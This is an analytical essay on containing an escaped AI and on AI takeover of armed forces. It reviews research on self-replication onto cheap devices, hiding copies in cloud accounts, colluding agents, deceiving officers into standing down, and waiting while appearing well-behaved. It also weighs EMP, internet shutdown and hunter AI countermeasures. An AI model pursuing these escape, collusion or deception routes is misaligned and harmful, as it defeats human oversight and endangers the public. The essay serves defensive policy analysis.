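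Smaller models avoid some of these difficulties. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with cheap internet-connected devices such as off-brand TV boxes. A model with 9 billion weights got AI running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps needed to copy themselves but made mistakes when they had to do all of them in a row. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests, where the researchers had removed some security measures. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match that performance by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the historical rate.

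Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in this. He is right that a small model on some TV boxes is not a crisis. Such a model would be far too weak to carry on a takeoff, but it would be very hard to eradicate. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, one of the world's largest botnets, and later used them to send infected computers a program that removed it. Zhou and Freeman point out that an AI that spread by itself would have no such central point to shut off.

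They also expect it to spread slowly, with the number of copies taking days to double. Suppose it starts on 100 devices and doubles every three days. It would be on about 320 devices after five days, 12,800 after three weeks and a million after 40 days. A government that took three weeks to respond, as OpenAI did in July, would face a large cleanup but not yet a worldwide one.

A more capable AI would have fewer places to hide, because a model with a trillion weights needs a server full of AI chips. But Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, suggested to Gulf News that an AI could run on a cloud company's chips, either by paying for the service or by using the account of a customer who didn't know it was there. Its developer could then no longer shut it down, and the cloud company could do so only if it knew which customer to cut off.

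The argument from scarce chips also gets weaker during a fast takeoff, when better software could make each chip about a thousand times as useful. If even part of that gain went into making models smaller, an ability that needs a rack of AI chips at the start might run on a good home computer by the end.

### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground causes no blast damage below, but its radiation knocks electrons loose in the upper atmosphere. These electrons produce an electromagnetic pulse, a very brief, strong electric field over a wide area. The field causes a voltage surge in wires, antennas and other conductors that can destroy the electronics connected to them.

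The field peaks at about 50,000 volts per meter, and beyond a certain point a bigger warhead hardly increases it. A one-centimeter antenna would pick up about 500 volts, enough to ruin small components. Longer wires pick up more, so equipment on long cables is most at risk.

Buildings weaken the pulse. Metal walls without windows reduce the field to about a tenth of its strength, so the same antenna indoors would pick up only 50 volts. Concrete and masonry weaken it less, but still significantly. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity, which helps against the pulse. Vermeer thinks the materials and design of large computing facilities may shield them especially well. Power lines, however, are long wires in the open air, so a pulse could black out a city while its data centers kept running on their generators until the fuel ran out.

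Nobody can be sure how much damage an electromagnetic pulse would do until someone sets one off. The best-known American nuclear test to produce one, in July 1962, put out some streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometers away, but hardly any microchips existed at the time.

Covering a large area would take a lot of warheads. To produce the strongest field on the ground, a warhead has to explode less than 100 kilometers up. The pulse then reaches more than a million square kilometers, but most of that area gets less than half the peak strength. The field exceeds 75 percent of the peak only over about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Kentucky. Vermeer's estimates follow from that figure:

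| Area to cover | Size | Explosions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Contiguous United States | About 8 million square km | 50 to 100 |
| A tenth of the world's land | 15 million square km | About 150 |

Covering all the world's land at the same rate would take about 1,500 explosions, nearly as many as the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States. The military couldn't set them all off at once, because each explosion disturbs the atmosphere, which needs an unknown amount of time to recover before the next one can work properly.

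Other nuclear states would have that time to decide what was happening. They would see American warheads exploding above their territory and their own infrastructure failing, which Vermeer says would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike. Washington could try to explain beforehand, but a hostile government would have little reason to believe it. The pulse would also damage the communications that both sides would need to avoid a war.

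Even without retaliation, the attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people. Vermeer warns that if the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, the United States would have crippled the computers, telephones and power supply that people needed to fight it. He concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option. It is hard to think of a case where it would be the best one, because a government that knows where the AI's computers are has less destructive ways to stop them, and without that knowledge it would have to attack nearly everything.

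### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would leave the AI's computers running but make it harder for its copies to spread and coordinate. Vermeer considers attacks on the internet's routing, domain names and physical connections.

The internet consists of roughly 200,000 separately run networks. Each announces to its neighbors which addresses it can reach, and they pass the information on. If the biggest carriers, which link the other networks together, all withdrew their announcements at once, nearly all of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these carriers are probably outside the United States, and automatic monitoring systems might reverse such a sudden change. An AI might also find new routes through smaller networks.

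Washington could more easily give orders to American telecom carriers, which might be enough to cut the country's networks off from the rest of the world. This would come close to the "international emergency firewall" that Wasinger and Yang propose. It could protect American networks from an AI that was still entirely abroad, but would do little about copies already in the country.

Shutting down the domain name system, which translates the names people type into the numerical addresses computers use, would do little to stop a capable AI. Twelve organizations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so the US government would have a real chance of getting them all to cooperate. The root servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and other computers store recent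 answers, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day. After that, people would have trouble finding websites, but the AI could use the numerical addresses.

Cutting physical connections would be harder for an AI to get around, but there are too many of them. The world has more than 1,000 active exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another. Undersea cables, of which more than 600 are active or planned, carry over 99 percent of internet traffic between continents. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything in time, but he thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic. Satellites, domestic lines and the private networks of large technology companies would still work.

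None of these measures deletes the AI. A copy on a server in Frankfurt would keep running after the exchange point there was shut down, and it might only have to wait for the connection to return. The people hunting for it would have to coordinate without the internet. The shutdown would also harm people immediately by disrupting banks, traffic control, emergency services and parts of the military.

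Even so, slower connections could hinder the AI by delaying the copying of large models. The table compares a fast data center connection with one a hundred times slower, such as a good satellite link.

| Model | Size of file | Time to copy at 10 gigabits per second | Time to copy at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights at two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 44 hours |
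| The size O'Reilly mentioned | 100 gigabytes | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| 9 billion weights at half a byte each | 4.5 gigabytes | 4 seconds | 6 minutes |

A 44-hour delay would give technicians a fair chance to notice the transfer and stop it, but a six-minute delay would not. A partial shutdown is therefore most useful against a large model that has not yet spread far, which is not the case Vermeer set out to study.

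### Using AI against the rogue AI

Vermeer's third option is to release other AI programs. He considers two kinds, and neither exists yet.

"Digital vermin", an idea from Vermeer's RAND colleague Edward Geist, would spread from computer to computer and waste processing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. They could do this without locating the AI, as long as they reached the machines it was using. They would need to be good at breaking into computers and able to change themselves as the AI fought back. Ideally they would also have a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards, but Vermeer treats this as optional because the AI might discover the switch and use it first.

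A "hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It is the only one of Vermeer's options that aims directly at eradication without destroying the hardware. The main difficulty is controlling the hunter. It might need as much freedom to act as the rogue AI has, and any restriction that kept it safe could make it lose. Vermeer suspects that it may be impossible to build a hunter that is both strong enough and under control.

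The hunter would have an important advantage in computing power. A government could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to rely on machines it had broken into. With so much less computing power, the rogue AI would also improve far more slowly. If it had escaped only recently, and its developer's data centers were still under human control, the hunter might soon be the more capable of the two.

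People would then have to trust the hunter. The quickest way to get a capable one would be to use the developer's best remaining model, which might be closely related to the rogue AI and share its faults. A hunter that joined forces with the rogue AI, as OpenAI's agents did with one another before the Hugging Face attack, would be much worse than no hunter. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that autonomous cyber agents built for armed forces are themselves a danger to the systems societies depend on.

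A well-meant program much simpler than a hunter/killer AI has already done damage. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that entered Windows computers through the same flaw as the harmful Blaster worm, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. It had a built-in expiry date, but it produced so much traffic that it clogged networks, including the one used by the US Navy and Marine Corps. A hunter/killer AI would also have to change its own code and choose new targets, which Welchia could not do.

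Vermeer still considers AI tools relatively more likely to work than the other two options, though highly speculative. This seems right, because only these tools could remove the AI without also taking away most of what people need to fight it. A government could also start with less dangerous versions, such as a program that searches computers for a known set of weights and reports what it finds to a human. This program doesn't need to spread by itself, and cloud companies could run it on their own machines without any break-ins.

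### Slowing the spread and cleaning up

The options work better together. For example, Vermeer suggests releasing AI tools to remove the rogue AI, then restricting the internet to limit its spread. He would use the nuclear option only if everything else had failed, and he warns that even all the options combined might not be enough.

Slowing the AI down could make it easier to contain. If the number of infected devices doubles every three days, it grows by about 26 percent a day, and defenders have to clean up more than a fifth of the infected devices every day just to stop the growth. If slower connections stretched the doubling time to 12 days, cleaning up 6 percent a day would be enough.

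Suppose defenders can clean 10 percent of infected devices a day. At the faster rate of spread, the number of infected devices would still grow by 13 percent a day. At the slower rate, defenders would win, but cleaning up a million infected devices would take about 290 days. No country could do without the internet for that long, so governments would need restrictions that people could live with for most of a year, such as limits on large data transfers or on connections to insecure devices.

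The last copies would be the hardest to find. Suppose an AI has hidden 50 copies in separate places and investigators have a 95 percent chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, the chance of finding them all is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. This supports the pessimists about eradication, but it is weaker evidence against containment, because investigators would probably find 47 or 48 copies and the few remaining might have very little compute.

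### Acting with other states

Vermeer assumes that the United States acts alone, because negotiating from scratch during a crisis would take too long. This assumption makes his conclusions gloomier. He thinks that if states had planned together beforehand, many local and national responses could replace one drastic global action.

Most of his practical obstacles would then shrink. The US government can't order a foreign carrier to change its routes, but the carrier's own government often can. In January 2011, Egypt's government cut off nearly all of the country's internet access within hours by giving orders to a few companies. The three foreign operators of root servers are all in countries friendly to the United States. Police forces already cooperate against botnets, as they did against Emotet.

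Somani and colleagues also recommend that developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures, and that companies, governments and AI safety institutes coordinate better across borders. A shared plan could begin with an agreed way to tell foreign cloud companies which model to look for and whom to call if they find it.

The weakness of this reply is that some states might refuse to cooperate. A government that distrusted Washington could suspect the alarm was a pretext for spying on its data centers. It might also want the escaped AI for itself. One such state could shelter copies indefinitely, and if it had enough advanced chips, the AI could go on improving there. But partial cooperation would still help, because an AI that could run only in a few uncooperative countries would be easier to watch, and other states could limit their connections to those countries.

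### Making infrastructure harder to attack

A state could also try to make a rogue AI less dangerous wherever it is running. Several experts told CBS News that a takeover of the whole internet was unlikely, but they worried about smaller disasters. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, thought that AI agents could knock out internet connections in one region by hacking a power station. Stronger protection for power stations would reduce that danger even if nobody found the AI.

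Vermeer has also worked on this approach and is more hopeful about it. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarize a RAND report on protecting systems from a superintelligence. They start from the fact that even a superintelligence has to obey mathematics and physics. Some calculations take too long for any computer, some information can't be recovered from the data available, and software can't move an object without a machine.

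They illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to send each other a message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. Each time AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob add a layer of defense. They take their encryption keys offline, shield their equipment against stray radio signals, and switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and that they use only once. However intelligent AIvan is, if it intercepts the message without the key, it learns only the message's length, because every message of that length is equally possible.

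AIvan could still try to persuade someone to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion doesn't always work and that an attempt may alert people. They recommend requiring several people to approve sensitive actions. If an AI had a 30 percent chance of persuading each official and needed three, it would have about a 3 percent chance (0.3³) of persuading them all. The chance could be much higher if the officials trusted one another or the AI could keep trying, but each further attempt would give someone another chance to report it.

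Each layer of defense uses up some of the AI's time, compute or energy and makes people more likely to notice the attack, though perfect protection is not guaranteed. This modest claim fits the backstop argument well, since states are short of time and warning.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an Effective Altruism Forum commentary on the RAND report, objects that human attackers have already beaten many of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm damaged uranium centrifuges at an Iranian facility that had no internet connection. Attackers can also trick people into opening a shielded room or giving away a password. The commentary argues that nobody should expect safeguards that humans can beat to stop a superintelligence.

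This is a strong objection to relying on any single safeguard. It is weaker against layered safeguards, because Stuxnet took skilled people a long time to build and did its damage at a specific type of facility. A rogue AI that needed as much effort for every target would be dangerous but slow. The disagreement is about how much a superintelligence could reduce that effort, and there is no evidence on this yet.

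The commentary's objection about time is harder to answer. The RAND report calls for people to test and reassess security repeatedly, which could take years, and a takeoff might last months. There is also a great deal to protect, including weapons, water, food supplies, nuclear power plants and self-driving cars. According to the commentary, it's doubtful that anyone will pay for all this while many leaders don't take the danger seriously.

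It nevertheless recommends that governments try. An AI developer's safeguards protect only against that developer's models, whereas a well-protected power station is harder for any AI to attack, including one used by a criminal or a hostile state. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should prioritize measures that avoid strategic disaster, whatever course AI development takes.

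This work has to be finished before it is needed. A utility that started now and took two years to replace its control systems would be ready for a takeoff that began in three years. If it waited for the first sign of a one-year takeoff, it would be only halfway through when the takeoff ended.

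## Whether an AI could defeat, disarm or take over armed forces

Nearly every method described so far needs people to carry it out. Technicians have to stop the generators, and pilots have to fly the aircraft if nobody can get into the building. The backstop argument assumes that these people still take orders from a human government and that together they are stronger than the AI.

The two sides disagree most about this premise. Steckler thinks it unlikely that a rogue AI could overthrow governments by military force. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that advanced AI systems could defeat the combined forces of the entire world if they aimed to. He means this literally, in that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

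### Dominating a nuclear state

An AI that could defeat, disarm or take over armed forces would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which takes much more than the ability to win a war. From 1945 to 1949 the United States had the world's largest economy and the only nuclear weapons, yet it did not dominate the Soviet Union.

Some people expect advanced AI to provide such a lead. Perry World House's skeptical essay *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicts that human-level AI will bring "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage" and be able to overthrow the US government.

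Nuclear weapons are the best reason to doubt that an AI could defeat or disarm armed forces. Nine countries have them (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, 2026). To dominate one of these countries by force, an attacker would have to destroy its weapons, shoot down its missiles or prevent anyone from giving the order to fire. Suppose the country keeps ten missile submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of sinking each one before it fires. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of sinking them all. For a 99 percent chance of sinking all ten, it would need a 99.9 percent chance of sinking each one.

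Better technology could change those odds. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials discuss whether future AI could make the oceans transparent, so that submarines could no longer hide. Even then, the attacker would have to hit every submarine at almost the same moment, along with any missiles and bombers on land.

A rogue AI might not need to destroy a country's nuclear weapons. These weapons protect the country by threatening something an attacker values, such as its own cities. *We're all going to die?*, an essay by a political scientist, doubts that this would deter an AI, since deterrence works on states but much less well on terrorist groups. If the AI's copies ran in the threatened country's own data centers, its generals would have no enemy territory to aim at. An AI that still depended on human power plants and chip factories would have good reason to avoid a nuclear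 war, since it would lose something too. Nuclear weapons are therefore a strong defense against an AI that tries to conquer a country from outside, but they offer little protection against one that gains control of the government from within.

### The case that an AI could overpower states

Karnofsky, Carl Shulman, Ryan Greenblatt and Ajeya Cotra have all described how AI could overpower states. Their stories differ, but broadly they rely on four premises:

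1. Companies will run a very large number of AI systems that are at least as good as the best people at research, planning and hacking.
2. Many of these systems will share a goal that requires taking power from people, and will cooperate to achieve it.
3. They will hide this until people can no longer switch them off.
4. By then they will control enough weapons, or enough of the people who have weapons, to win.

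Karnofsky's version of the argument doesn't require AI to be cleverer than people. Running a model takes far less computation than training it, so he estimated in 2022 that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces.

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) rely more on ability than on numbers. They expect superintelligence to surpass humans in military matters as well as in science. They point out that in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

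War is less like Go than the comparison suggests. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, argues that a smarter player will always find a way to win at chess, so nobody has to work out how, but that in the physical world somebody has to haul the material, and preparations for a worldwide attack are hard to hide. This is a good reason to ask how an AI would win, but it doesn't rule out that one could.

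The premise about cooperation between AI systems gained some support when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together. But a plot against humanity would require far more trust between AI systems than an attempt to beat a test. Any method that let AI systems verify one another's promises might also help people check what the systems were planning.

In a passage Steckler quotes, Cotra, who investigated that attack, describes how the premise about weapons could come true. As an AI company hands more work to its agents, a rogue group of them could gain control of the company and the development of future AI. By then, governments and armed forces might fully depend on those systems.

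Steckler grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI might want to seize power. He sees three possible ways it could get the means: taking control of existing weapons, building its own, or getting political and military leaders to order their forces to stand down.

### Taking control of existing weapons

In the most common version of the scenario, armed forces buy weapons that run on AI, give them more and more autonomy, and then lose control of them.

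*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) explains how automation could make it possible to take over armed forces. Today an order to take an island passes through many officers, who break it down into instructions for particular ships and units. Any of them can question or delay the order, and they can refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. Machines that always obey remove this protection. A hacker, an officer planning a coup or the AI itself could control an entire automated force by corrupting the top of its chain of command.

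Suppose 50 command posts each control an equal share of a force, and a rogue AI has a 10 percent chance of corrupting any one of them. If those chances are independent, the AI's chance of taking control of more than half of the force is far below one in a billion. The chance would be 10 percent if a single post controlled the whole force, or if all 50 posts ran the same model and a single flaw gave the AI control of every copy.

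Steckler replies that the US military is a long way from this point. He points to the size of its forces and to how little its drones can do alone. Most of today's "AI-enabled" drones have a human pilot and use narrow AI, made for a particular task. Someone has to switch on the small ones by hand, and crews load the larger ones onto catapults. Before an AI could take over this arsenal, the military would have to get rid of much of it and buy replacements that are still theoretical.

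He also gives examples of how slowly the military replaces things:

- Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete.
- The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, in nuclear command and control until 2019.
- In 1986 the Air Force recommended replacing the A-10 attack aircraft, which it had fielded in 1975, but it was still flying A-10s decades later.

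These examples are good evidence about aircraft and old computer systems, but weaker evidence about cheap drones. Ukraine had few small attack drones when Russia invaded in 2022, and by 2024 it was making about two million drones a year. A country at war can evidently change its equipment much faster than the peacetime Pentagon does.

Competition could have a similar effect without a war. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that China's military published in 2023 and 2024. They found that it was seeking AI for uses including command, surveillance and targeting. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that armed forces don't necessarily want to remove people from decisions. But he worries about a "battlefield singularity",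 a point at which AI has replaced people in much of the military and combat is too fast and complex for humans to follow.

An AI could also ground helicopters without controlling them. Helicopters need fuel, spare parts and orders, and armed forces increasingly manage all of these with software. Steckler is probably right that AI agents couldn't disable his company's equipment directly, but they might be able to send its fuel to the wrong base. Soldiers could fall back on paper and radio, but they would do it badly without practice.

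### What the Pentagon has handed over so far

According to The Nation (2026), the Pentagon's use of AI began with a narrow 2017 project that searched drone video for signs of insurgents' hideouts. By 2026 the military was using general-purpose models to help plan a war. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran.

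That is one target every 86 seconds. If 20 officers had checked them around the clock, each target would have received about 29 minutes of one officer's time. The campaign was one of two major combat operations within 60 days in which armed forces used AI, according to The Cove's *90 Second War*, an essay on an Australian Army website.

Access has spread well beyond planners. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI. Under a memo quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, three million civilian and military personnel would get leading models, at every level of classification. MeriTalk reports that in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on its secret and more highly classified networks. The agreements allow "lawful operational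 use", which Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized as far too broad.

Anthropic was not among the eight. After a dispute over its limits on military use, Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with it and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk. Yet Senator Elissa Slotkin told military officials at a hearing that all of their services were using Anthropic's AI, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. A product used this widely would be hard to remove quickly, even for a government that had already decided to remove it.

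Most of this is help with analysis, planning and paperwork, and gives AI no direct control of weapons. Some weapons act on their own, but they are narrow and fairly old. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes the Phalanx, a ship's gun that an operator can set to shoot down incoming missiles automatically. A Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* notes. Trump has ordered an update of that policy. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, some Democrats in Congress fear it will weaken human control.

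AI has changed nuclear weapons less. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Michael Depp report that nuclear uses of AI are getting less priority than other uses, and that China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes a danger that arises earlier, as AI enters the systems that predict an enemy launch and help planners stop it beforehand. A person could have full control of the launch button and still press it because of an AI's mistaken warning.

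### The report on the Chinese ship

In spring 2026, flawed intelligence linked to AI nearly caused a confrontation between the US and China. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), citing CNN, reports that US forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons.

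Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives a fuller account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found the error. One of CNN's sources said it "almost started a war".

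Justin Lynch, a defense specialist who appears in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, pointed out that the chatbot was not an autonomous weapon or a targeting tool. No AI took control of anything, and people caught the mistake. The case is better evidence of how an AI could influence a military without controlling its weapons, because once the claim was in the usual format, officers treated it like any other report and nearly acted on it.

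Another case had a worse outcome, though the evidence is less direct. On February 28, missile strikes on a school in Minab, Iran, killed 156 people. *Apologies to Caligula*, an opinion column in Common Dreams, summarizes a Bloomberg report that blamed outdated intelligence and overreliance on Maven. The US government has not accepted responsibility.

These cases suggest the military is coming to depend on AI for judgment faster than for weapons. Steckler's evidence about equipment is strong, but an analyst can be given a chatbot in a few minutes, while replacing a fighter aircraft takes decades.

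### Building its own weapons

A rogue AI that could not take over an army might try to build one. Steckler mentions that it could build or take over automated factories, or persuade enough people to do the manufacturing. His main objection is that physical bottlenecks would delay the work, and meanwhile the world would become more alert to the danger.

Even the Pentagon, with its money and legal authority, buys weapons slowly. According to a Cipher Brief article on military spending, it is seeking approval to buy more than 12,000 of one new type of missile over five years, or about 200 a month.

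Supporters of this scenario usually imagine robots that build more robots. To grow from 10,000 robots to two million, about as many as the United States has troops, an AI's force would have to double 7.6 times. That would take nearly eight years if it doubled every year, nearly four years if it doubled every six months, and less than eight months if it doubled every month. No existing factory comes close to copying itself in a month.

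*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* accepts that an AI needs this kind of industry and says the AI is most vulnerable to outside attack while building it. This supports the backstop argument, because a factory can't be copied to another country overnight. An air force could still destroy the AI's weapons factories even if it could do nothing about copies of the AI's weights.

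Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* lists biological weapons and self-replicating molecular machines as possible shortcuts, but raises doubts about both. The molecular machines may be physically impossible. If an AI killed everyone with a disease, the power plants would stop and the AI would shut down. It might keep some robots and solar panels, but these would break down without spare parts. Until it has an industry that runs without people, an AI that wants to survive has a reason to keep people alive.

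The best reply to Steckler is that the AI may not have to build anything in secret. Companies already want automated factories because they would be profitable, and governments want drones because their rivals have them. An AI could help build both. The construction would then be legal and popular, and no air force would bomb it. But humans would own the weapons, so the AI would still have to take control of them, and its ability to do that would again depend on how much freedom people had given it.

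### Getting leaders to stand down

An AI might not have to fight if it could persuade, deceive or threaten the people in command. *Singularity Race* (Hopkins, 2022), a thesis at the US Army's staff college, lists the abilities that an adversary could gain from a superintelligence, including impersonating people in real time, manipulating behavior and commandeering legitimate authority.

For this to work, as Steckler describes it, both leaders and their subordinate forces would have to comply, which is a serious obstacle. If a president suddenly ordered the army to surrender to a computer program, generals would question the order, and some units might fight on anyway. The AI would also have to do this in many countries with different systems of government. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure* suggests that the AI would rule secretly through human figureheads, but notes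 that taking over one country first would give other AIs time to take over others.

People can also decide that their machines are wrong. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, saw a warning that five American missiles were on their way. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and correctly reported a false alarm.

Petrov's case is less reassuring about a rogue AI, because a rogue AI would try to get officers to do nothing. Armies train soldiers to refuse orders to commit crimes, but an order to stay in barracks until further notice sounds lawful. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials checked the false report because armed men were about to board a foreign vessel. If the AI had wrongly reported nothing unusual on board, no aircraft would have taken off and nobody would have had a reason to check.

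Threats are riskier for the AI than deception. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat is more believable if the target expects a machine to carry it out, because a machine would not back down out of fear. A rogue AI that controlled nuclear weapons could therefore be very hard to resist. But getting control of them would be difficult, and after any open threat, every government would know it had an enemy. If the AI threatened a power grid instead, people would have a strong reason to disconnect the grid from computer networks.

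An AI could avoid fighting armed forces by waiting. Astral Codex Ten describes this as the third main path to takeover, after disease and molecular machines. The AI behaves well, companies release it, and it takes over most jobs while the remaining officials rely on it for advice. The army doesn't have to be told to stand down because nobody orders it to fight. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* criticizes optimists for telling a pleasant story about AI and critical infrastructure instead of asking what will happen without a convenient miracle.

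Waiting also carries risks for the AI. Its developer might retrain it or replace it with a new model that has different goals, and a rival's AI might move first. The longer it waits, the more chances people have to discover its goals. Still, armed forces can do less to counter waiting than any other way an AI could get past them.

### Whether the obstacles compound

Steckler doesn't regard any single obstacle as insurmountable. His conclusion rests on their "compounding unlikelihood".

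If the obstacles are independent, the arithmetic supports him. Suppose a takeover requires six steps, such as escaping, hiding, gaining compute, winning officials' trust, getting control of weapons and beating whatever forces remain. If each has a 50 percent chance of success, the chance that all six succeed is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 percent.

But these steps, like the five premises of the backstop argument, are not independent, because the same AI would be attempting all of them. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the AI is extremely capable and succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time. Otherwise it succeeds at each step 35 percent of the time. The average success rate for each step is still 50 percent, but the chance that the AI succeeds at all six rises to about 19 percent.

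| Assumption (average success per step is 50 percent in every row) | Chance that all six steps succeed |
|---|---|
| The steps are independent | 1.6% |
| One-in-20 chance of an extremely capable AI | 5% |
| One-in-four chance of an extremely capable AI | 19% |

Nearly all of the 19 percent comes from the case in which the AI is extremely capable. Adding more obstacles therefore reduces the total much less than Steckler's argument implies. The total depends mainly on how likely an AI is to be capable enough to overcome every obstacle.

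Correlation also helps people, because having several routes is less of an advantage to an AI when the same weakness would block them all. If the three routes each had a 5 percent chance of success and were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 14 percent. If the AI would either succeed by all three or fail at all three, the chance would be 5 percent.

Failures can also make people more careful. If each of the six steps carried an additional one-in-five chance that someone would discover the AI and stop it, the 19 percent would fall to about 5 percent. This is the strongest part of Steckler's case, though an AI that was extremely good at everything else would presumably also be good at avoiding discovery.

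A low chance of success might stop an AI from trying. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* observes that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many ways. If takeover is harder than that, an AI has to weigh the possible gain against what it would lose by failing. An AI that expected a 5 percent chance of success might prefer to cooperate, or to wait until its chances improved.

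Nobody knows the true values of these numbers. *We're all going to die?* warns that percentages for unprecedented events express personal confidence and can look more precise than they are. The calculation still shows that Steckler can't get to a very low probability just by counting obstacles. He would also have to show that an AI able to overcome most of them is unlikely, or that people would catch it along the way.

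### How the speed of takeoff matters

A fast takeoff would give armed forces little time to automate. If a military replaced 5 percent of its equipment each year with weapons that AI could run alone, it would replace only 5 percent during a one-year takeoff, compared with half during a ten-year takeoff. If AI can do all AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures forecasters now think likely, armed forces would still be using mostly today's equipment when the takeoff began.

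A slow takeoff would give everyone more time, including the AI. Armed forces could test their new weapons, recover from smaller failures and learn which systems not to trust. They could also become so used to AI that they no longer knew how to fight without it.

| Route | Fast takeoff (about a year or less) | Slow takeoff (several years or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Take control of existing weapons | Most weapons still need people | More weapons run without people, but armies have had time to test and separate them |
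| Build its own weapons | Little time to build factories | Enough time, but the factories are visible unless people have approved them |
| Get leaders to stand down | Officials have little time to check the AI's advice | Officials trust the AI more, but have seen more of its mistakes |

In the worst case, a military might spend ten years handing its weapons to fairly harmless AI and come to depend on it. A fast takeoff might then produce a superintelligence that could take control of those weapons within months, leaving officials very little time to react.

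A fast takeoff followed by a long wait would also be dangerous. The slow equipment replacement cycles Steckler describes would protect people during the takeoff, but a superintelligence that nobody suspected could spend the next decade advising the Pentagon on what to buy. Old aircraft and floppy disks only delay this danger, because armed forces can choose to replace them.

### Keeping armed forces independent of AI

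In September 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna called on the Pentagon to ensure it could immediately shut down any AI in US defense systems, according to RT's *В США призвали Пентагон предусмотреть возможность немедленного отключения ИИ* (2026). 360.ru's *Луна призвала Пентагон создать механизм отключения ИИ в оборонных системах* connects her remarks to Amodei's call for AI companies to slow down.

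Such a switch would be useful only if the military could still function after using it. A general who expects to lose without AI will hesitate to turn it off during a battle.

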